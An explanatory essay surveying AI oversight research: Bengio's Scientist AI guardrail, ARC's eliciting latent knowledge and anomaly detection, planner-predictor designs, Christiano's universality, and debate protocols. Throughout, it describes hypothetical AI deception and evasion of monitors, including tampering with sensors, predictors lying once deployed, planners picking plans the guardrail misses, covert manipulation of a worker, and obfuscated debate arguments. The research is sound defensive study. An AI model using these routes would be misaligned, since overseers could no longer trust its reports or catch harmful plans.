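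In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) divide agency into three parts: the ability to affect the world, goal-directedness and intelligence. They aim to limit the first two while increasing intelligence. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, however, does give the predictor "a single overarching aim", which is to model the world accurately. So the owner is supposed to learn the predictor's aim from how LawZero trains it.

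Ordinary language models learn from text that mixes facts with lies, opinions and sales talk. Bengio would first rewrite the training text so that every statement in it is true. A proven theorem can stay as it is, but a claim on a website becomes "this website claimed on this date that...". In the factory's records, "the gauge read 5 ppm" and "the inspector wrote that the air was clean" would both be facts. That the air was clean would remain a hypothesis, which the predictor would have to judge by how well it explains the rest of the records.

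The owner could then ask "Would the inspector write that the air was clean?" for the human simulator's answer, or "Is the air clean?" for the direct translator's. This removes a weakness of the earlier training method, because nobody rewards the predictor for agreeing with the inspector's opinion of the air. If the inspector is often wrong in cold weather, that is another fact about inspectors for the predictor to explain.

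Bengio and colleagues require "X is true" to be among the possible explanations whenever somebody has claimed X, so that the predictor learns to use the factual form. The predictor assigns each explanation a probability, and training adjusts those probabilities according to how well the explanations account for the data. Training never rewards the predictor for what happens after people act on its answers. Developers also can't choose between versions of the predictor by how well they did once deployed, because that could favor a version that had manipulated events to make its forecasts come true.

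In Bengio's talk, the predictor then answers "true" if the probability is close enough to 1, "false" if it is close enough to 0, and "unknown" otherwise. Future harm is rarely certain either way, so the overseer asks about its probability, for example whether the chance of foul air is below 1%. The statement that the chance is below 1% is either true or false given the data.

As a guardrail, the predictor would let a plan through only if it was confident that the probability of harm was below the limit. It would block the plan if its answer was "false" or "unknown". Bengio accepts that the predictor might work something out and not report it. He argues that, with enough data and computing power, it would not confidently assert a falsehood, and that this is enough for safety. In the worst case he describes, it reports only what people could have worked out for themselves. It would then answer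 "unknown" for a plan beyond human understanding, and blocking that plan would protect the owner's painters.

That is a much milder failure than ARC's human simulator, which confidently reports foul air as clean. The difference comes from the training labels. If the factory owner used ARC's labelling method, she would label the air after looking at the gauge, so her conclusion would go into the data as a fact. Bengio would record only the gauge's reading. If the data-preparation software mistakenly records "the air contained 5 ppm" on a night when someone had altered the gauge, the confident error returns. Bengio and colleagues have so far specified what this software must do, but not an algorithm that does it.

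### Does the theorem apply to Scientist AI?

Friedl and colleagues remark in one sentence that their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI, but they don't work out how. Francis Rhys Ward is an author of both papers, so the remark doesn't come from a rival group.

The theorem about evaluators doesn't easily apply to a predictor, because no evaluator rates its answers about hidden facts. The same researchers also prove a more general lemma. If the training situations fit two goals equally well, and the training method might return any capable agent, it may return one with the wrong goal. A predictor could face this problem with two theories that Bengio and colleagues described in 2024. One theory is about harm and the other is about recorded harm, and they disagree only when somebody tampers with the records.

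Bengio and colleagues reply that the simplest explanation should win. One fact about the air can explain the gauge reading, the inspector's note and the painters' headaches. They expect facts of this kind to dominate, and the distinction between "true" and "claimed" to carry over to new subjects as language does. But they present both as assumptions that experiments must check. When a questioner asked Bengio which part of the plan would be hardest, he said he couldn't completely rule out that the meaning of the hidden variables would drift.

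The safety case itself claims less than the theorem rules out. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would still lead to more than a chosen level of harm. They prove that, at any point in training:

Probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with the same training score, with each predictor weighted by how likely random initialisation is to produce it. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The formula therefore allows a small chance of failure, and Friedl and colleagues rule out only a guarantee of success.

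The proof doesn't establish that C and R are small. Bengio's talk argues for a small R by analogy with the board game Go. If only one move in 100 is good enough to beat a strong opponent, and a game takes 100 such moves, random play wins with a probability of 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. A predictor would likewise need to make a long series of well-chosen errors to manipulate people into disaster. The argument for a small C is that training never rewards the effects of an answer, so it doesn't push the predictor toward those errors.

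The analogy works best for a scheming predictor. A human simulator's errors all come from one simple rule, "say what a person would think", rather than from separate moves in a game. That rule could produce thousands of wrong answers about altered gauges without any coordination. Bengio and colleagues would answer that such a predictor departs from the correct probabilities and so gets a worse training score. This is a good answer if departures on questions about hidden facts do worsen the score, which again depends on the words keeping their meaning.

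The two papers also define honesty differently. Friedl and colleagues compare an agent's answer with the agent's own beliefs, while Bengio and colleagues compare the predictor's answer with the probability that follows from its data and starting assumptions. By the second standard, a network could give a good answer even if its internal activity contained a better one. Bengio and colleagues concede that some beliefs might never be put into words, so they have not fully solved ELK. They argue that exploiting such beliefs to cause serious harm would require the long series of errors that they consider improbable.

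LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (July 2026) described the work as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and it proposed experiments to test them. The case doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or the safety of larger agents built around the predictor, though LawZero is now working on such agents. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, puts LawZero's funding at about $35 million and notes that full-scale training from scratch would be expensive. Bengio and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning an existing language model could provide some early evidence, but their design calls for a predictor that doesn't start from one.

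### Checking why the forecast looks good

Around the end of 2022, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposed instead checking whether a good-looking forecast arises for the usual reason. This doesn't require a reporter that can describe what is happening in the vault.

The method starts with a set of cases in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault. Researchers try to explain why the predictor forecasts a steady image in those cases. In a predictor that simulates physics, the explanation might be that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. They then check whether the same explanation accounts for the predictor's forecast under a new plan. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the image stays the same, but the atoms have changed. The usual explanation no longer applies, so the researchers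 reject the plan.

This approach looks at how the predictor reaches its forecast, so the theorem about training on behaviour doesn't apply to it. It might work even on a predictor with a hidden goal. The Alignment Research Center imagines one whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It predicts accurately during training to survive, then gives false forecasts once deployed to help a robot rebellion. Its forecasts vary in training because its beliefs about the world vary, but during the rebellion they vary because its strategy varies. A method that detected this change could expose the false forecasts without anyone knowing the predictor's goal.

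In practice, a good reading can have many causes, and researchers may not know which of them are acceptable. The Alignment Research Center's answer is to be suspicious of rare causes. Suppose the paint shop's gauge gives low readings in training for these reasons:

| Reason for the low reading | Share of low readings |
|---|---|
| The fans are running | 60% |
| The windows are open | 30% |
| Nobody is painting | 9.9% |
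| A new filter is cleaning the air | 0.05% |
| Someone has altered the gauge | 0.05% |

The owner doesn't know which reasons are bad, but she has chosen her training nights carefully and is sure that bad reasons account for less than 0.1% of the low readings. Any set of reasons that covers at least 99.9% of the low readings might therefore be the full set of good reasons. Every such set includes the fans, the windows and the idle paint shop, so she can accept a plan that relies on any of these. She rejects a plan that relies on the altered gauge, because some of the sets leave it out.

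Some sets also leave out the new filter, so she would reject that too, even though it works. This is a serious problem if she wants the AI to find better ways of doing things. Likewise, if nobody ever tried to rob the vault during training, the method might flag an effective new defence as readily as a tampered camera.

The Alignment Research Center suggests using more than one sensor to tell clean air from a tampered gauge. Suppose the factory also tests the painters' blood. If a new filter cleans the air, the clean air causes both a low gauge reading and a good blood test. If someone has altered the gauge and forged the blood test, both results still look good, but clean air is no longer their common cause. The researchers could look for the earliest point at which the explanations of the two results meet, and accept the plan if that point is clean air, as it normally is. They had mostly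 set this idea aside until they had a better account of what an explanation is.

That was the main gap in the programme. At the time, the Alignment Research Center was spending about a third of its research on defining explanations precisely enough for a computer to use, and another third on using them to detect anomalies. It also had to find the explanations inside a real predictor, and it thought there was a good chance that no method could do this.

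## What if whatever chose the plan knows more than the predictor?

Even if researchers solve these problems and give the factory owner a direct translator, a reporter that truthfully conveys what the predictor believes, its answers will be only as good as the predictor's model of the factory. That model will have gaps, which become much more dangerous if the planner has information the predictor lacks, because the planner can then choose plans whose consequences fall in those gaps.

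### A predictor that stops tracking the diamond

An honest reporter can be wrong even when the predictor forecasts every sensor reading correctly. *Is ELK enough?*, a write-up of joint work with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Rob Miles, shows how this could happen in ARC's SmartVault, the building that guards a diamond. One group of plans replaces every sensor's output with a simulated feed of what the sensors would have shown if the AI had done nothing, which is a diamond sitting on its pedestal. Nothing in the feed reveals the switch, and the real sensors never come back on. The rest of the plan could be anything, so the diamond might stay where it is or a thief might carry it off.

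The predictor has to forecast the feed. Once the simulation takes over, the real diamond no longer affects the feed, so the predictor can save computation by ignoring it. It must still track the simulated diamond, which behaves just as the real one would have if the AI had done nothing. The easiest way to do that is to reuse the part of its model that used to represent the real diamond. When the owners ask "Is the diamond in the vault?", the direct translator reads that part of the model and answers "yes", even if the thief has the real diamond.

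ARC originally argued that a predictor must know about a photograph taped over the lens, or it could not forecast such a steady image. That still holds here, since the predictor must know that a simulation is producing the feed. But it can know this without knowing where the diamond is.

The researchers say that a trained predictor could take this shortcut, and that it would then forecast perfectly and a little more efficiently than one that tracked both diamonds. They don't claim this is likely, but ARC wants a method that works in the worst case, so it can't dismiss even an unlikely possibility.

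Owners could catch every plan in the group by also asking, "Have the sensors been tampered with?" An honest reporter should be able to answer, because the shortcut works only if the predictor knows that the real sensors are gone for good.

The researchers are worried because they began with a simple question about the diamond, a physical object, and ended up needing another about how the AI sees it. A plan that builds a cleverer AI may escape both questions, so they need a third to catch it. They could find a suitable question each time, but they suspect there are many more such cases. The owners might have to think of all the extra questions before they could rely on the answer to the simple one, which was attractive because it seemed to spare them from guessing the trick in advance.

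### Can an AI exploit something it doesn't know?

In the discussion under *Is ELK enough?*, a commenter asked how such a mistake would lead to disaster. ARC wanted a reporter that never gives an answer when the AI clearly knows a better one, which is a weaker requirement than always being right. If the AI has lost track of the diamond, the reporter may be wrong about it, but the AI also can't use the diamond's location in a plot against its owners.

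The reply was that this treats the AI as a single mind, but ARC's design has a separate planner and predictor. The planner might be preparing the theft while the predictor never works this out, though it could if it needed to.

Suppose the factory's planner has 10,000 candidate plans, of which 100 are dangerous. The predictor recognises 95 of these and misses five. The owner rejects the 95 and would accept any of the other 9,905. If the planner has no further information about which plans are dangerous, its choice amounts to a random pick from those 9,905.

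| What the planner wants | Dangerous plans it can recognise | Chance that the plan it gets approved is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Something unrelated to danger | Any number | 0.05% |
| To avoid danger | The same 95 as the predictor | 0.05% |
| To cause danger | The same 95 as the predictor | 0.05% |
| To avoid danger | All 100 | 0% |
| To cause danger | All 100 | 100% |

The 0.05% is 5 divided by 9,905. If the planner can recognise only the 95 plans that the predictor catches, its attitude to danger makes no difference. A malicious planner would want to use one of the 95, but the owner would refuse, and the other five look harmless to the planner too. If it can recognise all 100, its attitude determines whether the plan it proposes is dangerous. A loyal planner avoids the five plans that the predictor missed, and a malicious one always picks one of them. The malicious planner needs to recognise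 only one of the five, since it can keep proposing that one.

So the AI's goals are irrelevant only if the predictor knows whatever the planner knows. The owner's rule uses P(H | *a*), the probability of harm if plan *a* goes ahead. But she also knows that this planner chose *a* out of 10,000 plans, and her rule is safe only if that fact adds nothing:

P(H | *a*, the planner chose *a*) = P(H | *a*)

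With the malicious planner that recognises all 100, the left side is 1 and the right side is about 0.0005.

A planner that only looks for savings can choose plans the predictor is wrong about as reliably as a malicious planner would. Suppose the five missed plans save money by skipping some maintenance, and the predictor doesn't account for the fires this maintenance prevents. Those five plans would then have the highest predicted savings. A planner that picks the accepted plan with the highest predicted savings would choose one of them every time, even if it has no information about fires.

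A guardrail like Bengio's Scientist AI faces the same problem whenever it checks plans from an agent that knows something it doesn't.

### Letting the reporter see inside the planner

The same commenter thought that a separate planner was "obviously doomed" if the owners wanted safety in the worst case. The planner has information about how and why it chose its actions, while the predictor is given only the actions. He compared this to plagiarism, which is easy to commit but hard to detect from the text alone. A student who copies an essay knows where it came from, but a teacher who has only the essay might have to search everything ever published to find the original.

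A teacher who could watch the student write would have a much easier job. The commenter's remedy is to give the reporter a similar view of the planner. He imagines one large network that does most of the thinking in shared layers, with three small parts, called heads, on top:

- The predictor head learns by forecasting data.
- The planner head learns to propose actions from people's ratings.
- The reporter head learns to answer questions, using whatever training method solves ELK.

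Nearly all of the planner's knowledge should then be in the shared layers, where the reporter can use it too. To be safer still, the designers could feed the planner head's weights, internal activity and outputs into the reporter. People would use the reporter's answers to rate each proposed plan, and the designers would train the planner on those ratings.

Another commenter pointed out that ARC's design is different because its predictor starts from a complete sequence of actions. It is hard to see how the planner could share a computation that needs a finished plan. The reply was that the network could build the plan one action at a time, starting with none and using the actions chosen so far to propose the next one.

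These exchanges considerably changed the conclusion of *Is ELK enough?* Its author accepted that the examples would not apply if the reporter had access to the planner, and came to see the post as showing that ELK is hard without it. He also noted that ARC's report had not stated such access as a requirement.

Sharing layers also helps if training teaches the planner to plan a year ahead when the owner can only judge the next day. If the planner and reporter learned separately, the planner could start proposing plans whose dangers lie further ahead than the reporter can predict. In a shared network, the reporter could draw on the planner's new understanding of the coming year. But it would still have to learn to put that understanding into words, and the planner head might compute something that never reached the shared layers. An owner who rented her planner from another company might not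 be able to see inside it at all.

Access to the planner would also help with dangers that are too rare to find by testing. If the owner had experts investigate 100 of the 9,905 acceptable plans at random, they would have about a 5% chance of examining any of the five dangerous ones. ARC now hopes to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour from a model's weights, without needing an example of it, and then train the model to lower that probability. The owner could use this method to estimate how often the planner chooses dangerous plans, which could be far more often than they turn up in a random sample. ARC still needs estimation methods that work for a wide range of computations.

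### Turner's objection to chasing a high score

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, thinks it is a mistake to build a planner whose goal is for its plans to score well with an evaluator. In 2022 he argued that such a planner has a reason to look for the evaluator's mistakes. If the evaluator estimates how many diamonds each plan will produce, the planner's goal is a high estimate, and diamonds are useful only as a way to get one. A plan that fools the evaluator into giving an enormous estimate serves that goal better than a plan that produces a realistic number of real diamonds.

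He illustrates this with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about whether she would judge him to be working hard. If he cared about her judgment, he would gain from finding ways to fool her. If he cared about the work itself, he might still make mistakes about what counts as hard work, but he would have no reason to look for them.

Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train an evaluator that could withstand an equally intelligent planner, and about 90% confident even if the evaluator were somewhat smarter than the planner. One of the schemes he lists as ones to give up is a planner that aims to make an ELK reporter report that the diamond is in the room.

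The objection applies most directly to a planner that tries to make the reporter's answer as favourable as possible. The factory owner's rule gives a planner less reason to do this, because every plan below her risk limit passes and a lower estimate has no added benefit. But a planner that wants something she would refuse still has a reason to find a plan that passes when it shouldn't. Turner's objection is also only about what the finished AI wants. He doesn't object here to people scoring an AI's behaviour during training, as they would in the shared-network design, as long as the AI doesn't come to want the score itself.

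His alternative is to train an AI that cares about diamonds directly. Critics replied that this also requires a good evaluator. If the AI holds a picture of a diamond up to the camera during training, and the people training it reward it because they think the diamond is real, it may learn to care about pictures of diamonds. To teach it the right goal, they have to notice the trick, which requires the kind of help a reporter is supposed to give.

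The critics also said that an evaluator only has to be good enough that this particular planner can't exploit its mistakes, and that it can examine more than the finished plan. Suppose the plan is to make a certain DNA sequence and release it in a pond. An evaluator that sees only the sequence may have no idea what it does, but the planner that designed it probably knows. If the evaluator can follow the reasoning that led to the sequence, it has a much better chance of finding out.

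Turner's alternative would not help an owner who hoped to avoid the question of goals, because she would have to be confident that training had given the AI the goal she intended. The critics' version lets her avoid that question, but only if the evaluator can keep up with the planner.

### How much does the overseer have to know?

Almost three years before ARC's report, Paul Christiano tried to define what keeping up would mean. In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), he considers a question-answering system A, which might be a team of people with AI assistants, and a computation C. He wants A to be better informed than C. In the factory, C is the planner, and A is the owner together with her predictor and reporter.

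Learning something true can make some estimates worse. If the owner learns that the fans have a new motor, she will become more confident that the air is clean, even on the one night when a bird's nest is blocking the duct. Christiano therefore rejects as impossible the obvious definition of knowing more, which would require A's estimate to be closer to the truth on every question.

He asks instead whom an informed observer would trust. Let 𝔼 stand for the observer's expectations, 𝔼¹ for A's and 𝔼² for C's. A's beliefs dominate C's if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs:

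𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

In other words, however much the observer learns about what A and C believe, she expects A's estimate to be right on average. Let X be 1 if a plan is dangerous and 0 if it is safe. Suppose the owner's side estimates X at 0.0005 and the planner estimates it at 1. If the owner's side dominates the planner, an observer who hears both estimates will still say 0.0005. In the example with 10,000 plans, she would instead accept the planner's estimate, because the planner recognises all 100 dangerous plans. The owner's side therefore does not dominate the planner.

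When A does dominate C, C's hidden motives stop mattering. Christiano explains in the discussion that if C is up to something and A can't tell, that is no evidence that anything bad will happen. This meets the owner's condition that the planner's choice tell her nothing new about the danger. His example is a C that proposes a computer design with a hidden backdoor. If the backdoor would really let an attacker take over the computer, A will know about it.

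To compare A with C, one has to decide what C believes. A can answer questions, but C may be a program that never does. Christiano suggests several ways to work out its beliefs. For example, one could assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer from its moves which positions it thinks are good, or assume that it is trying to play like a human and infer what it thinks a human would do. The inferred beliefs depend on the assumed goal, so the owner still seems to need to know C's goal. A commenter raised this problem, arguing that deducing an agent's beliefs from its outputs is, in general, no more possible than deducing its preferences.

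Christiano avoids having to choose one interpretation of C by requiring A to dominate the beliefs that C would have under *every* reasonable interpretation. Strange interpretations make this only slightly harder, because beliefs assigned to C arbitrarily are no more likely to be accurate than guesses. The owner therefore doesn't have to read the planner's goal, but her side must be at least as well informed as the planner would be under any goal she might reasonably attribute to it.

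No fixed A could do this for every C, since there is always a more sophisticated computation. Christiano therefore lets A grow with C and writes it as A[C]. He hopes A[C] would need to be only slightly more powerful than C. In practice, it could use C as a hint, for example by sharing C's weights and internal activity throughout training, much as the reporter and planner share layers in the design above. He calls A universal if A[C] dominates C for every C.

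The definition does not require A to win every time. C might act on an assumption that A considers silly and turn out to be right by luck. Someone who selects from a great many computations may also find one that fools A. Christiano responds by treating the whole process, including the selection, as the computation that A has to dominate. For the factory, this means the owner's side must understand both the search through 10,000 plans and the plan it produces. It would have to know, for instance, that the plans with the biggest predicted savings are often the ones whose dangers the predictor has missed.

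The observer's knowledge matters too. Someone who knows little chemistry might trust A completely and fail to foresee a chemical accident that would be obvious to a chemist. Christiano expected a better definition to remove this dependence on the observer, but he did not have one.

Christiano was most worried about computations that work well for reasons nobody understands. Suppose C has searched through many programs and found one that predicts events in a room by simulating every atom in it. If Alice and Bob are in the room, the simulation predicts what they will do, but only as movements of atoms. Its record of success is a good reason to trust it, so A can't dismiss it and has to find the connection between the atoms and Alice. Christiano hoped that finding such connections would not be much harder than finding the simulation.

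Other methods might not look like reasoning to a person, and A would have to learn what they imply about the world from their success alone. Christiano considered several candidates for A, including debates between AIs before a human judge. He did not think any of the practical versions would plausibly be universal without some further idea.

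## What if the overseer cannot evaluate the predicted effects?

Suppose the predictor has all the information the planner has, and the reporter passes on its forecasts accurately. The factory owner asks what a plan will do and gets a correct answer, but she may still be unable to decide whether to reject that outcome. Nobody may be able to explain how the plan works, or people may disagree about whether its result is good. The plan may affect things she has no concept of, or have more effects than she could ask about. Its effects may also arrive long after everyone at the factory has died. Some of these difficulties barely weaken the substitution argument, but others are serious problems for it.

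### The result is plain but nobody understands the method

In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a list of reasons to expect disaster from powerful AI. One was that people can't tell from such an AI's output whether the consequences will be good. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a revised version of the list, argues that a powerful AI considers options people would never think of, and that its outputs act through a world people only partly understand. If we want its plans because it knows things we don't, we won't know enough to work out everything those plans will do. Yudkowsky thinks an AI whose plans we could fully follow in advance would have to be much weaker than humans in the relevant field.

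He compares our position to that of people in the thirteenth century who are given the design of an air conditioner. Even if the design is correct in every detail, they can't see why the air comes out cold, because they don't know the physics.

They would, however, understand the sentence "the air in this room will be cold". An overseer with a true forecast can likewise ask about the result without understanding the method, as in the example of the diamond stolen by incomprehensible technology. In the comments on ARC's announcement, Christiano added that such a question can have a clear answer even if nothing a person could do would reveal it.

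So the substitution argument still holds when people can't understand the AI's method but can evaluate its predicted effects. It also offers a way out of a dilemma that Christiano described in an interview with 80,000 Hours. In his example, an AI recommends a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse and permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do for them. If they had a true forecast in plain terms, they could approve the design because of its predicted results.

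In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano replied that Yudkowsky's claim about checking was probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because checking a solution is much easier than finding one in almost every field of research. He also doubted that AI systems would need to understand much that people don't to transform the world, since their speed and low cost might be enough. But he agreed that checking has limits, because an AI might tamper with sensors using facts so unfamiliar that people couldn't recognise the tampering even after studying the proposed actions for a very long time.

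Their disagreement is mostly about what people can learn by studying a plan, which matters less to an overseer who has the forecast. Yudkowsky's claim still applies to her in part, because she has to know about *all* the important results. Thirteenth-century buyers of an air conditioner would ask whether it will cool the room, but not whether leaking refrigerant will damage the ozone layer.

### The result is plain but people disagree about its value

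Suppose the AI proposes to replace the night shift with machines. The reporter truthfully tells the owner that nobody will be hurt, costs will fall by a fifth, and 40 people will lose their jobs. The owner finds this acceptable, but the painters do not. They agree on the facts, so another forecast won't resolve their disagreement.

Christiano and colleagues note that the natural question to ask an AI is "How good are the consequences of action A?", but they consider it far beyond the kind of question they hope the reporter can answer.

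The substitution argument still holds here because the missing information is about people's preferences, and knowing the AI's goals wouldn't supply it. If the owner learned that the AI sided with the painters, she would only have one more opinion to consider. However, the argument's conclusion is only that outcomes the overseer would reject will be rare, so a great deal depends on who the overseer is.

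If the overseer is a committee, it also needs a voting rule. Suppose ten members each object to 10% of plans, independently of one another. If any member can block a plan, the committee will reject about 65% of them. If blocking a plan takes six objections, the committee will reject about one in 7,000, even though the forecasts are the same.

### The effects involve things people have no concepts for

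Christiano and colleagues mainly want what they call narrow elicitation, which means getting true answers to questions people already understand, when the right answer would be clear to anyone who knew what was happening. They accept that important things may happen that people have no way to ask about.

They think there is a good chance that this is enough to deploy powerful AI safely. If AI systems keep people safe and give them room to grow wiser, people can leave the hardest questions until later. In a future that is going well, it will be clear whether people are alive, healthy and happy. The overseer can therefore reject a plan if its forecast leaves this unclear, without deciding whether the strange beings in the forecast still count as people.

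Mark Xu, a co-author of the report, added in the discussion that the world may become strange much faster than people can learn to understand it. He hoped that narrow questions would give AI systems a reason to keep people's immediate surroundings understandable, so that people would have somewhere to think.

In practice, the overseer would ask why things look normal. The owner sees healthy painters on a monitor and assumes the painters are healthy and the camera works. But the picture might show actors, machines built to look like people, or the real painters with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons. In each case, the scene looks normal only because someone has worked hard to make it look that way. A narrow reporter has to tell the owner whether her simple explanation is true, but it doesn't need to explain what happened if it isn't.

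Christiano and colleagues give the example of a chair that someone secretly replaces with an identical one. Saying that the chair looks the same because nothing happened to it would be false, even if the swap relied on principles nobody understands. An answer such as "something beyond your understanding happened" would be good enough, because it would warn the overseer.

Outdated concepts can work too. Imagine overseers who think flu comes from miasma, or bad air, and an AI that knows about viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the AI should say that miasma was present, because the overseers use the word for whatever real thing causes such outbreaks. If a terrorist poisoned the guests instead, it should say there was no miasma. Christiano and colleagues admit that the boundaries are fuzzy, because the idea of miasma isn't rich enough to support many clear statements.

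Narrow elicitation reveals interference with a person's mind only where people have some theory of how that part of the mind works. Suppose Alice asks Bob to pick a number from 1 to 10, and he says 7. She expects no explanation except chance. If tiny machines in Bob's brain had nudged him towards 7, Christiano and colleagues would still accept "chance" as the answer, since they treat the machines like any other detail of brain chemistry that people don't understand. But if Alice asks for the capital of France and Bob says "Paris", she assumes he said it because he knows the answer and is being honest. If a machine has replaced that part of his brain and is producing the word, the reporter must not say that he answered "Paris" because he learned it at school.

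Another of their examples is an alien form of life. People might need concepts they don't have yet to decide whether it has moral value. A reporter could tell them how many of the creatures a plan would destroy, but they still wouldn't know whether to object.

Charlie Steiner, a commenter on the announcement, was happy to rely on people for judgements they are basically competent to make, but he worried about assuming, until something goes wrong, that they are competent to make every judgement of interest. This is a problem for the idea that unclear cases will serve as a warning, because the overseer has to notice that a case is unclear, and the thirteenth-century buyers would find nothing unclear about a cool room.

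An overseer who cannot evaluate damage to the ozone layer could still ask whether more people will go blind or develop growths on their skin, which are effects of that damage they would recognise. The argument for reading predicted consequences instead of goals holds for any harm that eventually has effects the overseer understands, provided someone asks about them. It fails for harms that never have such effects, such as the suffering of a creature that nobody recognises as alive.

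### Noise or a hidden plan?

Christiano and colleagues also admit that narrow elicitation can't distinguish "noise in the environment" from a clever plan that works for reasons people don't understand. Some of what the predictor represents about the world has no equivalent in human concepts, so even an honest reporter has to describe it as chance, whether or not someone arranged it.

Suppose the factory's accountant is undecided about a purchase that the AI wants, and the lights flicker in a pattern that makes him slightly more agreeable. He approves the purchase, and the owner asks why. If the flicker came from a loose wire, the best answer in her terms is "He could have gone either way." That may also be the best answer if the AI chose the pattern for its effect on him. In the earlier example of the 10,000 plans, the predictor's model didn't include the danger. Here the predictor may model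 the flicker's effect exactly, but that information is lost when the answer is put in the owner's terms.

Repetition could expose the AI, as it would with the dangerous vent settings. If the AI needs 20 approvals from people who each say yes half the time, it will get all 20 by luck only about once in a million attempts. A plan that needs only one approval would leave no such evidence.

She can also ask about the result. With a narrow reporter, she can find out whether people are really safe, for reasons she doesn't understand, or are dead and only appear safe on camera. If the accountant's purchase is going to poison the painters, she will find out by asking about their health. She will miss the hidden plan if it causes no harm that she can recognise within the period she asks about, for example because it slowly changes what she wants. The AI's goals then matter again, because she is attributing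 to luck something the AI may have chosen.

### There are too many effects to ask about

Even if the owner understands every effect, she may not have time to ask about them all. Suppose a plan has 10,000 effects, ten of them unacceptable, and she can ask about 200. If she picks the 200 at random, she has about an 18% chance of finding any of the ten.

The overseer can cover more effects by asking broader questions. "Will anyone at the factory be injured this year?" covers many effects at once, but only injuries. She could let the AI decide which effects to mention, but it might leave out one she would have cared about, as Bostrom's genie might when it summarises the future.

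Another AI could look for what the first one left out. Christiano and colleagues suggest a similar check on the reporter's training data, in which an AI critic would point out how a person's confident answer might be wrong. They expect this to be fairly easy for an AI that can predict both the truth and what people will believe.

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a more systematic version called debate, in which two AIs argue against each other and a person judges who wins. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One AI writes a large change to a program, and the other claims that one function will return the wrong value. The first AI goes through the function step by step, and its opponent disputes a step that relies on a library of existing code. The first AI cites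 the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the system uses a different version. The judge now only has to check which version is installed.

A debate about the owner's plan could work the same way. One AI claims that the plan has no unacceptable effects, and the other wins by finding one and showing it to her, so she doesn't have to search through 10,000 effects herself.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

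In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report testing debate with human debaters and judges. They fixed several problems by changing the rules, but a dishonest debater could still often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. In BlueDot Narrated's audio version of the post, *Debate Update*, they say they have no fix for these obfuscated arguments, which they warn may seriously limit debate.

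The standard example uses prime numbers. Suppose a debater claims that 8,633 is prime. A quick test shows that it isn't, but doesn't reveal its factors, 89 and 97. The debater divides the numbers between 1 and 8,633 into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. At least one of these claims must be false, and the opponent has to say which. This is easy for 8,633, but if the number is the product of two very large primes, no known method could find a factor in a reasonable time, so both debaters know that the argument is wrong without knowing which claim is false.

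Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules of debate so that the opponent doesn't have to find the error. One AI, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller claims, and the other, Bob, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses a claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They go on to debate that claim, and a person judges the smallest claims at the end. Alice also earns rewards along the way if she correctly predicts how Bob's estimates will contradict one another.

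Suppose one of Alice's ten claims is false and neither of them can tell which. Bob can report this by giving each claim a 90% chance of being true and the whole argument a 0% chance. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she uses the same trick in the next round, his error shrinks to at most 0.01. Alice's reward depends on the size of his error, so she gains very little.

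Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice with a suitable argument can beat any Bob. They also prove that for any dishonest Alice, some Bob beats her on average without using much more computation than she does.

A suitable argument has to be stable, meaning that small doubts about the supporting claims can't cause large doubts about the conclusion. If each supporting claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, then:

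P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

The number ρ measures how fragile the argument is, and ε here is unrelated to the owner's risk limit. Suppose the AI claims that most of 99 studies find a new solvent safe. If 66 do, at least 17 of them must be wrong for the claim to fail. That is about a quarter of the 66, so ρ is about 4. If only 50 studies find it safe, one mistake is enough, and ρ is 50. An honest Alice with only fragile arguments may lose even when she is right. The owner would then reject some good plans, which is much safer than approving bad ones.

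The proof also assumes that an honest Alice can correctly answer every smaller claim her argument might lead to. It treats the judge's answers about the smallest claims as the truth, so it doesn't cover people's systematic mistakes. It shows only that a good Bob exists. Constructing him would require the true answers, so developers have to hope that training finds him. Alice can use only a few claims per round, because Bob's work grows exponentially with their number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, caused by how they had defined stability.

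*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of debate that removes some of these weaknesses. Bob can win by showing that Alice's argument is too fragile. Otherwise, he picks one of her claims to examine further. If Alice is lying when she says that 66 of the 99 studies support her, at least 17 of those 66 claims are false, so a random choice will pick a false one about a quarter of the time. After three such rounds, Bob has at least a 1 in 60 chance of reaching a false claim that the judge can recognise as false. Repeating the debate 300 times would give a more than 99% chance of catching Alice. Without debate, the judge might have to check 970,299 (99³) of the smallest claims.

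The guarantee now covers each individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do substantially better on these problems without making assumptions about how human judgement works. This kind of theory usually assumes that the AI can already solve very hard problems. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) questions that assumption and argues for building the theory around learning instead.

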